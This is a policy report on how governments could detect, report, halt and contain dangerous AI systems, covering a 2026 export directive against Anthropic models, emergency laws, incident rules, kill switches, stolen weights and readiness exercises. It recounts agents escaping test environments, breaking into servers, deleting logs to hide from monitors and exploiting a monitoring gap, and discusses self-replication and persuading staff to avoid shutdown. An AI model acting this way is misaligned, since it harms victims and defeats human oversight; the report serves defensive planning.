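Section 3(c) limits what officials can do under the June order, but not under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, even a foreign employee in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the models' safeguards and expose their full hacking ability.

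Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. It disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody late that Friday, June 12 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only, and Anthropic's foreign staff. On June 30 the company announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

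As a response, this was fast. The legal footing was much weaker. Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It then sets out why both are contestable:

- Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology.
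- In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export.
- A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks this power now.
- The second ground concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. A customer with employees in Canada sued to strike down the directive. Because the department lifted the controls after 18 days, the courts may never rule on whether the directive was lawful. That would leave the next official who considers such a letter with the same uncertainty.

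The directive was also narrower than the shutdown suggests. It restricted only foreigners, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept the models running for American staff and continued training successor models. In the research scenario, where the danger lies inside the company, a similar order would remove some of the scientists but leave the system running.

### General emergency powers

Governments that lack specific powers over AI may turn to laws written for war, shortages or disasters. In the United States, the Defense Production Act is a promising option for getting information. Section 705 lets the president require reports, issue subpoenas and inspect records and premises as needed to administer the Act. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Act to require reports from developers. Defenders of the order argued that the Act plainly covered information about a technology important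 to defence. Critics replied that Congress wanted the president to know what industry could produce for the military, not to regulate safety. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

Using the Act to halt a model would be harder. It lets the president prioritise defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities, but this power to get things made doesn't seem to include a power to forbid them. The government could try to block a dangerous training run indirectly, by claiming the developer's data centre for urgent defence work. Opponents might then cite the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman couldn't seize the steel mills without authority from Congress, and they seem to have the stronger case. Congress must also renew most of the Act from time to time, so officials should check that it is in force before relying on it.

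The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad. In the theft scenario, the government might use the Act to freeze a foreign buyer's assets or stop a cloud company from serving the buyer. The Act is poorly suited to a purely American accident. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would surely claim that the exemption covered them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges may read its general wording narrowly.

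Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader. Ministers can make emergency regulations within hours, and the regulations can prohibit activities and requisition or destroy property. Ministers can do this only if an emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law may be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

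On paper, ministers could use the Act to switch off a data centre in Britain. Its definition of an emergency would probably cover an AI system that was disrupting power, money or communications. It is much less certain to cover a system that was only improving itself very fast inside a laboratory, because ministers would have to show that serious damage was about to occur, and some scientists would say it wasn't. Lawyers also disagree about using the Act for emergencies that a government saw coming. Ministers declined to use it in the covid-19 pandemic, partly because they had time to pass other legislation, while critics said using it would have given Parliament more control. Opponents may argue that a government with years of warnings about AI also had time to legislate. In practice, ministers could not use the Act to stop an American developer whose computers are in the United States.

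Emergency powers are easiest to justify once the damage is visible. Governments that intend to rely on them can save time by drafting the orders beforehand and getting legal advice on the weak points, but they will still have to show that there is an emergency.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer tests an unreleased model's hacking skill. The model gets onto the internet, finds a password, enters a small company's server, copies some files and deletes part of its own activity log. Nobody is hurt, and the company spends a few thousand dollars on repairs. This scenario is a mild version of what happened in 2026.

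| Regime | Is a report due from the developer? | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | No | Voluntary: CAISSI and the NSA's AI centre |
| California | Only if the deleted log counts as deception showing a materially greater catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days after discovery |
| New York | Same test | Its AI office, 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Same test | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, 72 hours |
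| European Union | Possibly, if the breach is "serious" and the Act covers the unreleased model | AI Office, 5 days under the code |
| United Kingdom | No | Voluntary: UK AISI |
| Australia | No | If the victim runs critical infrastructure, the victim may have to report to the national cyber agency, within 12 or 72 hours |
| China | Probably not, since the damage is small | If the incident is severe enough, the provincial internet regulator, within 4 hours |

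Under the American state laws, whether the developer must report the incident depends on the deleted log. An official who wanted the report would argue that the agent hid its actions from the people monitoring it, and that the exception for tests doesn't apply because a hacking test isn't designed to provoke that. The developer's lawyer would answer that copying a small firm's files is weak evidence of a risk of killing 50 people or destroying a billion dollars' worth of property, and would probably win. If the log were intact, the official would have hardly any argument, and no report would be due.

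Whether a report is required depends more on the harm that results than on how serious the agent's behaviour is. If the server had belonged to a hospital and a patient had died, all three states would probably require a report, and the European deadline would be at most 10 days, assuming that the Act covered the model. The agent would have escaped in exactly the same way. Requiring a report whenever an agent escapes, whatever the outcome, would better help governments learn of a dangerous tendency before it kills anyone.

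Punishment is also uncertain. The June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to enter computers illegally. But the main federal statute applies only to intentional unauthorised access, and nobody at the developer intended the break-in. Prosecutors might look for an employee who knew that the agents were escaping and let the test continue. The victim could sue for its losses, but in this case they would barely cover its legal fees.

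### The case against broad powers

Critics of stronger powers can point to the June directive, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer. Selected American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were cleared to use Mythos 5 after two weeks, but other customers had neither model for at least 18 days. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses that prompted the directive were minor and also present in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). If that is right, customers lost access to the models for little gain in safety.

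False alarms would be frequent even with careful officials, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 1 warning in 100 concerns a dangerous system, and reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly condemn 5% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 warnings, they would halt 9 dangerous systems and about 50 harmless ones, so only 15% of halts would be justified. Requiring a second, fully independent review of the same quality to support each halt would raise that share to roughly three-quarters, but it would let through about 2 of the 10 dangerous systems instead of 1.

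The best way to limit the harm from mistaken halts is to set stricter requirements for longer ones. An official might be able to order a pause of a day or two on modest evidence, while a longer halt would require a second review and a judge's approval. Companies halted by mistake would then lose days. Even a short pause could do harm, though, if hospitals or banks rely on the system.

Abuse is a more serious worry, because better evidence does not prevent it. The government never published its letter to Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk four months earlier, and Just Security reports speculation that officials were singling it out. Outsiders cannot check that suspicion while the reasons stay secret. A president could use a power to halt models against a company that had criticised him or refused him a contract, and might only need to threaten to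 use it.

Denying the government any specific power doesn't remove this danger, though, as June showed. Officials who lack a suitable law use an unsuitable one, with no published criteria and no timetable for appeal. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law with those features would restrain a bad official more than current law does, provided that courts can act within days.

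Cost is a weaker objection to reporting duties than to halts. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies, expects developers that already comply with California's and New York's laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before 2028. The state laws also let developers meet some requirements by complying with equivalent federal rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must publish a list of the federal rules that qualify. Audits will cost more, since few people have both the technical skill and the independence that Illinois requires. Supporters of innovation fear that such burdens will add up. CNAS shares this fear but argues that a disaster would hurt the industry more, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hurt nuclear power.

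The last objection is that the reports themselves could help thieves, because an agency would hold every developer's accounts of how its models escape, which safeguards fail and where the weights are kept. Governments do not always keep such information safe, as CISA's exposed access keys suggest. California lets only staff who need the information see reports on internal use, and exempts those reports from public records requests. Collecting less would be safer still. A first notice needs only the time, the systems affected, the model version and a contact. Officials can read the sensitive transcripts at the developer's offices, under the same kind of restrictions that Illinois allows for auditors, but only if the law gives them the right to enter.

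## Stopping or containing the system

An order to halt an AI system works only if someone can carry it out. Wasil and colleagues consider a scenario in which a system rapidly improves its own successors. They say that in the first 48 hours after officials detect the danger, the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring together experts in AI and national security. How much these steps achieve depends mainly on who holds the weights. A developer may be able to switch off a model on its own computers within minutes, but once outsiders have copies, no single company or government can switch them all off.

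### The first 48 hours

To halt development, the developer has to stop training the system, stop staff and other AI agents from using existing versions, and stop work on any successor the system is helping to build. The developer needs a current list of every job that runs the model, in rented data centres as well as its own. Without that list, it could announce a halt while a forgotten experiment keeps running.

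During the first 48 hours, it is usually better to halt a model and keep its weights offline and under guard than to delete it. The developer can restart a halted model if the alarm turns out to be false, and investigators can study it to learn what went wrong. Deletion is permanent, destroys evidence and achieves little if somebody else has a copy. The drawback of keeping the weights is that someone could steal them.

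In the research scenario, earlier versions of the system designed most of the controls meant to hold it, so officials could not assume that a shutdown program would work. Staff who can cut the power or network connections by hand have a second method that does not rely on the system's own code. Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers might have to report in advance how they would shut down or delete a model in an emergency.

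To secure the weights, the company has to find every copy, including backups, and reduce the number of people and programs that can reach them. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building, because weights are large files:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted transfer rate

If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief can copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. Limiting the connection to one megabit per second stretches this to about three months, which gives security staff far longer to notice the theft. Such a limit is easier to apply to a research cluster than to a public service, which has to send out a lot of data, and it doesn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

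The experts' meeting needs people who can say whether the system is still running, where the weights are and what would break if it stopped. Some of them should come from outside the company, since in the scenario the system has won over part of the staff. Officials can ask for a halt before the meeting. If the model is still internal, a mistaken halt delays research by a few days, which is much less serious than the possible harm from waiting.

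### Who can stop the model

| Where the weights are | Who can stop the model | How fast | Main cost | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the developer's computers | The developer, or whoever runs the data centre | Seconds to hours | Delayed research | Little, unless the developer deletes the weights |
| On the developer's servers, open to the public | The same | Minutes to hours | Customers lose the service | Actions that agents have already taken |
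| Stolen or published | Each holder of a copy | Perhaps never | Diplomatic conflict, and defending whatever the model could attack | The copying |
| On computers whose owners do not know | Each owner, once somebody tells them, with help from hosting companies and police | Weeks or longer | Searches, repairs and disconnected systems | The copying, and any damage before removal |

The speeds for stolen and hidden copies are guesses, because no government is known to have faced either problem with a truly dangerous model.

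An AI agent can act on someone else's computer while its model runs elsewhere. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents ran commands on another company's machines, but as far as is publicly known, the model controlling them never left OpenAI. OpenAI could have stopped the attack by stopping the model. Programs the agents left behind might have kept running, but they would have received no new instructions. When officials hear that an AI system has "escaped", they should find out whether its weights have moved or it has only acted on computers it shouldn't have.

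### A model on its developer's own computers

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

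Roughly nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after a human knew about the problem. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described what staff are expected to do when the company's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The run in September continued for five times that long.

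Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, notes that American lawmakers are pushing for AI kill switches. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which suggests that a law only requiring companies to have a kill switch would not be enough. OpenAI has since built a central system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts model output across its research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This is a large improvement, but it does not shorten the time people take to decide.

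OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they check. A company under pressure from competitors might be tempted to monitor less, and its staff could then miss behavior they need to stop.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own training in the second half of 2026:

| Developer | What it stopped | What continued | Length |
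|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, from September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | The start of pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks |

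The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop training on its own computers and will sometimes do so despite the expense. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its executives had an obvious reason to avoid unsettling investors at that time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if its security work had not progressed enough by January.

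None of the pauses was complete. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August measure covered only some aspects of training. Anthropic's delay was even easier because the company postponed a training run rather than interrupting one. In the research scenario, where modest experiments could together produce a much stronger system, exempting smaller projects might not remove the danger.

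The companies also chose when to stop, and the models ran on machines they controlled. The pauses therefore provide little evidence about stopping a system that resists shutdown by hiding its activity or persuading staff to keep it running. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. The pauses also provide no evidence about recovering copies, since no model is known to have spread outside the company.

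A voluntary pause is also hard for outsiders to follow. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the September pause as the company's second in three months. OpenAI announced it five days after it began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, but the company did not announce this until October 23. For those three weeks, a government that relied on public statements would have thought training of the most capable models was still paused. Officials who want to depend on a pause need direct notice of when it starts and ends, and preferably a way to check the company's computing records.

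Competition law may complicate a joint pause by several developers. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government that wants rivals to pause together may have to tell them that cooperating for this purpose is lawful, or order the pause itself if it has the power.

### A model that serves the public

Switching off a public model is technically no harder than switching off an internal one, but the effect on its users makes it difficult. OpenAI says that its public services are more centralised than its research systems and that it has tools to shut them down quickly, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers within hours of a government letter.

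Developers normally give customers months to prepare before retiring a model. OpenAI announced on June 11, 2026, that it would retire GPT-5 and several other models on December 11. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) calls six months the usual notice. After that date, software that still requests GPT-5 gets an error, because OpenAI does not redirect requests to another model. Versions that customers have adapted for their own work stop the same day. For most programs, changing the model's name is enough, but the replacements reject some of the old settings, and one of them costs four times as much for input. In an emergency shutdown, customers would have to make these changes in hours, with no chance to test them.

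Stopping a widely used AI system would affect a very large number of people. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Large companies are also moving from chatbots to agents that carry out parts of their business. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

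Most of those users could manage without the model for a week, so the total number of users is a poor guide to the cost. A rough estimate would be

daily cost = users × share with no adequate substitute × average daily loss for each of them

The cost of shutting down a widely used model depends heavily on how many users have no adequate substitute. Suppose a model has 800 million users, and 1% of them have no substitute and lose $50 each a day. A shutdown would cost $400 million a day, or $7.2 billion over 18 days, which is how long most customers went without Anthropic's models in June. If only 0.1% had no substitute, the total would be $720 million. These figures are invented, and an average loss in dollars obscures the worst cases, such as a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent referrals. A government can't easily reduce the number of users, but it can press hospitals, banks and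 its own agencies to keep a second supplier or a manual procedure.

Switching to another developer's model helps less when several models share the same flaw, and it doesn't help if researchers find a way around safeguards that works on every leading system. An older model from the original developer may then be the best fallback, provided it lacks the dangerous ability. The developer could automatically reroute requests to it, so customers would get worse answers instead of errors.

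Officials can also ask for less than a full shutdown. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. With the same approach, the public could keep using a chatbot while its agents lost access to their tools. This would stop most of what went wrong in 2026, with much less disruption than a full shutdown. It would do little against someone seeking advice on a biological weapon, because the answers themselves are dangerous. In that case, the developer could limit the model to customers it has vetted.

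A model is also harder to stop when the government depends on it, since the June memorandum may require a developer to get permission before disabling a model that the military relies on. The more widely any model is used, the more evidence officials will probably want before they agree to switch it off, and the more harm it can do while they wait. This is a strong reason to act during internal deployment, when a halt affects only the developer's staff. After release, a shutdown can't recall the messages that agents have sent or the data they have copied.

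### Stolen or published weights

Once somebody outside the company holds the weights, the developer can no longer stop the system by shutting down its own copies. Wasil and colleagues write that a government might then need major international coordination with everyone who has the weights. Each holder can shut down its own copy, but a state that stole the weights to gain an advantage would not want to do so.

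The remaining measures have to be taken before the theft. If intelligence agencies learn that a foreign state is planning one, the government could order the data centre into lockdown, warn the suspected attacker through diplomats, or disrupt the attacker's hacking operations. For the most dangerous systems, Wasil and colleagues suggest moving research into a highly secure national laboratory, with security clearances for key staff and computers cut off from outside networks. This would slow the research, which a worried government might welcome even if the developer did not. Anthropic has taken a smaller step in this direction by training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News.

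After a model's weights are stolen, a government can try to limit how much use the thief gets from them. A state that wants to build stronger successors needs many advanced chips, so it might be slowed down by export controls and by cloud companies that refuse to rent it computing power. These measures are less useful if the thief already has enough chips or only wants to run the stolen model as it is.

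Published weights spread more widely but usually first appear in places that officials can find. A hosting site can take the files down, and reputable cloud companies may refuse to run them. These steps would reduce casual use, but people who have already downloaded the model could still use it, and any of them could upload it again.

Open-weight models catch up with closed ones even if no closed model is stolen. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. So when testers find a dangerous ability in a newly released closed model, officials should assume that anyone may be able to download a comparable model about 120 days later. If word of the ability took 84 days to reach the government, as news of the Medicare breach did in Australia, only about 36 days would remain.

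The lag also limits what one company can gain by pausing. Anthropic's six weeks are about a third of the four-month lag. If Anthropic stopped for four months while others carried on, open models would reach roughly the level at which it had paused, and the public could obtain a similar ability. Supporters of a pause can reply that defenders could use those months to repair software, improve the screening of orders for biological materials and test the safeguards. Both points seem right, so a pause by one developer can give defenders time to prepare but can't keep an ability from the public.

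Epoch's figure is for general capability, so it is only a starting point for estimating the lag for any particular danger. UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, and some abilities may take longer to spread because open developers lack the data or have no interest in them. Planners should probably prepare for a lag of four months and not count on having longer.

### Copies on computers whose owners do not know

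A model that could copy itself onto other people's machines would be harder to stop than one a person had stolen, because nobody would have a list of the copies. To do this, it would need to obtain its own weights, find computers powerful enough to run them, and keep running undetected.

UK AISI tests some of these component skills separately. Its first trends report, from December 2025, found that models' success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests were controlled and simplified, and the institute cautions that models are unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would face active defences and have to complete the whole sequence.

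Suppose replication took four steps and a model succeeded at each one 60% of the time. It would complete the whole sequence in about 13% of attempts, and 20 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because a defence that blocks one copy would probably block the next. The steps may also be much harder outside a laboratory than in the tests. So the test results are a reason to watch for replication and to guard the weights, but they don't establish that current models can spread on their own.

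Large models are somewhat easier to contain because there are few places where they could run unnoticed. The most capable models need many specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres whose operators monitor their electricity use and bills. Smaller models can run on ordinary machines, so this protection will weaken if they keep improving.

If copies did spread, responders would face a problem like that of controlling an epidemic. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. Then

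copies after n rounds = starting copies × Rⁿ

| R | Copies at the start | Copies after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | About 107 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 | About 6,200 |

Responders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, though they don't have to find every copy at once. They also can't stop early. If they remove 99% of 10,000 copies and then stop, and the last 100 double every week, there will be 10,000 again in under seven weeks. Unlike a pathogen, a capable system might also notice the search and change its behaviour, for instance by lying dormant, so an epidemic model is too simple here.

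The owners of the affected machines would have to do most of the work. They need a description of what to look for, instructions for removing it and permission to disconnect a system that their organisation uses. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that, after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, CISA has urged advance authorisation as well as tighter access controls. A night-shift technician who already has authority to isolate a server can do so at once, without first waking a director and giving the intruder more time to move to other machines.

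### Options of last resort

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is the most detailed public analysis of what a government could do if a hostile system had already spread around the world. It considers only a system that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It examines three measures with worldwide reach that the United States might, at least in theory, take alone and at short notice.

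The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings shield what is inside them, and large data centres may be especially well protected. The pulses might well destroy the power grids that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear states could mistake the detonations for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons.

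Shutting down the internet would be less violent but perhaps no more achievable. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, so traffic can usually take another route. Many of the companies whose help the United States would need are abroad. The US government has more influence over the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of its 12 main operators are based in the United States. But people need that directory more than software does, and a capable system might manage without it. A shutdown would also disconnect banks, emergency services and the responders.

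Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the system without removing it. People would then have to find and erase the copies without using the internet to coordinate. The shutdown would be worth the disruption only if they had a plan for what to do during it.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs against the hostile one. Some would spread and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete its copies. This would be more targeted than the other measures, but no such tool has been proven to work. Its operators could also lose control of it, leaving a second self-spreading program to contain.

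Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on coordinating before a crisis. That conclusion seems well supported for a system that has spread everywhere. It does not extend to smaller emergencies, because the paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer thinks these measures would probably be better whenever responders can identify specific targets. Officials should therefore use them early, while there are still such targets.

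### When the system or its victims are abroad

Most of the harder cases involve more than one country. A government can send police to a data centre on its own territory, but it has to ask another government to act on copies of the system elsewhere. That government may suspect a trick, particularly if it is asked to switch off valuable computers.

Governments also need to establish quickly who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council's senior committee during a worldwide cyberattack. They first had to advise the president without knowing the attack's source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through global infrastructure with no known motive. RAND found that proper attribution was key to shaping international responses. Until the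 players had it, a hostile state was an obvious suspect, and retaliating against an innocent country could have created a second emergency.

If a government discovers that its own country's system is behind such an attack, it may be able to prevent this by saying so quickly. After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Wasil and colleagues had called for this kind of infrastructure in 2024. Either government could use the channel to tell the other that an attack was accidental, ask it to shut down copies in its country, or explain that a planned disconnection was not an act of war.

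The value of a communication channel between rival states will depend on whether each side believes the other. A state that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to claim that an AI system had acted alone. A message with technical evidence, such as the network addresses involved and the times of the agents' actions, would be easier to believe because the recipient could compare it with its own records. Sharing that evidence might reveal security weaknesses, so officials need to decide beforehand how much they are willing to show a rival.

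Stopping one developer may also shift the danger to another. If an American company halts a system that speeds up AI research, a Chinese competitor could continue, or vice versa. Wasil and colleagues speculate that in the weeks to years after the first 48 hours, the United States would probably nationalise development of such systems and explore a treaty with China that both sides could verify. Without a treaty, they expect the United States might run its own national project while restricting China's access to chips and research. They acknowledge that the two countries could then race so hard that scientists would have too little time to make the systems safe. A government-run project would still face the competitive pressure that led the company in the scenario to refuse a pause.

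## Checking readiness before an emergency

Almost every step described so far takes longer if officials have to work it out during the emergency. CISA took longer to deal with its exposed access keys because it had to write a response plan while responding. A government can check beforehand whether it has a plan, whether staff have practised it and whether it can reach enough specialists. It can also estimate how many days it would need to act.

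### What a usable plan contains

Wasil and colleagues want plans for specific AI scenarios, with flowcharts, contact details and guidance on the most important actions. Their example is a US Department of Transportation guidebook that firefighters use when a vehicle carrying dangerous chemicals crashes. A firefighter can look up the substance and read how far to keep people away, without needing to know the chemistry. A similar guide for AI would let a duty officer who has never trained a model take the right first steps.

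The plan should begin with triggers, events that officials agree in advance will set off a particular action. Without them, people may spend the first days arguing about whether an emergency has begun. The triggers below are illustrative:

| Trigger | Immediate step | Decision for a named official |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment without permission | Ask the developer to keep its logs and confirm whether the agent is still running | Whether to seek a pause in similar tests |
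| Monitoring of a highly capable model fails, or someone tampers with it | Ask the developer to stop the model until monitoring works | Whether to send inspectors |
| Several models in a row beat the forecast for AI research ability | Interview the developer's research staff | Whether to seek a halt to internal use |
| Model weights leave the developer's control | Alert intelligence agencies and cloud companies | Whether to contact foreign governments |

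The monitoring trigger is based partly on the October Key Practices. The Vanguard USA reports that the practices call for shutdown policies covering monitor outages and tampering, so a developer would not have to wait for proof of harm before shutting a system down.

Officials can test a trigger on a past incident by working out when it would have gone off. In the Hugging Face case, the first trigger in the table would have gone off on May 26, 46 days before the attack began, if OpenAI had told the government. A trigger that required a confirmed victim would have gone off on July 16, after the attack had ended. One set as high as California's definition of a catastrophe would never have gone off. But the earliest trigger will produce the most false alarms, so it should prompt only a small step, such as a phone call.

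The plan also has to say who takes charge. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a proposal from the time of the Biden executive order, assigns each kind of threat to a lead agency, which writes the response plan. The American testing institute would temporarily lead on any threat that fits no category, so that an agency handles every report. The president and the National Security Council would take over for pressing threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people. This death threshold works better for weapons than for automated AI research, where nobody could give a credible estimate of deaths. The proposal puts the cost of an office to receive and sort 100 to 1,000 reports a year at $8 million annually.

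The plan should list the name and direct number of someone at every developer and major cloud provider who can stop a model, and of a deputy. Staff should call these numbers every few months, because people change jobs. The plan should also name the government official who makes each decision, the law that allows it, and the person who takes over if that official does not answer within, say, 30 minutes.

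Responders also need a way to talk if they can't trust their usual systems. An agent that has entered a network might read the email of the people trying to remove it, and a cyberattack could take email down. Printed phone numbers, a few phones on a separate network and an agreed meeting place would meet most of this need. Callers should have a way to prove who they are, since AI systems can imitate voices.

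### AI in national emergency plans

The US disaster agency, FEMA, runs a national assessment to identify which realistic threats would be hardest to manage, what harm they would do, and what the country would need to cope. FEMA then sets targets for those needs. If FEMA leaves a threat out of the assessment, the country has no target to measure its readiness against. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues found no AI-related risk in the National Preparedness Report, which describes the country's progress.

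A year later, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to add AI to existing incident-response doctrine. NIST counts the Key Practices as progress on that recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov. The practices mostly cover what developers should do. They do not specify which official decides whether to seek a halt or what the government does in the first 48 hours. In November 2025, CNAS was still urging the government to prepare contingency plans for AI scenarios. Officials may have written some since without publishing them, in which case outsiders cannot judge them.

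Britain has acknowledged the risk more openly. Its 2023 National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that wears down a country's security or economy. The register gives worst-case scenarios only for acute risks, such as pandemics and power failures, and departments and local responders use those scenarios to decide what to prepare for. Because AI is listed as chronic, the register gives them little help in planning for an AI emergency that unfolds within a week.

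Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has published guidance based on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". The institute warns that an organisation may suspend far more of its systems than necessary if it cannot see how far a problem has spread. This is useful for governments too, because better monitoring can make a shutdown less disruptive as well as earlier. But the guidance is for organisations that run AI systems and does not replace a national emergency plan.

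### What exercises have tested

CISA held its first AI exercise with private companies in June 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, it lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. Participants had to work out what information to share, how companies and government should deal with each other, and where they could work together. In January 2025, CISA released a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents, which drew on this exercise and a later one.

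An exercise of this kind can reveal that two organisations don't know whom to call or that each expects the other to act. It is unlikely to reveal that an inbox is checked too slowly, because the participants are already talking to each other. An unannounced test message sent in the middle of the night could have exposed that problem at Services Australia months before OpenAI's email arrived, at almost no cost.

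One successful drill is weak evidence that an office is ready. An office that mishandles one message in five would pass a single drill 80% of the time but would pass ten independent drills in a row only 11% of the time.

Organisers also affect the result by choosing what to tell the players. In the RAND exercise described earlier, the organisers told players that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the cyberattack. The exercise could therefore test how officials would respond once they knew this, but not whether an intelligence agency would find it out within a week. To test that, organisers could give players server logs and conflicting reports and let them decide whom to ask.

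The organisers also decide how the imaginary AI system behaves. If it stops when ordered to, the players will conclude that their shutdown procedure works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, so organisers should run the same scenario at least twice, once with the shutdown failing. Even then, an exercise provides good evidence about people and procedures but very weak evidence about what an actual system would do.

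Some events called exercises are closer to discussions. *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day workshop that CIGI, a Canadian research centre, held in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed what the next generation of AI systems could mean for national security. Fourteen months later, agents tried to break into the website of Canada's national archives, and the government did not hear of it for another four months. The workshop may have made senior officials more aware of the risk, but a discussion could not give the archives' servers a way to detect the attempt.

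Short exercises are useful because staff can repeat them. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An hour is too short to test a whole government, but it is enough to give each new duty officer some practice.

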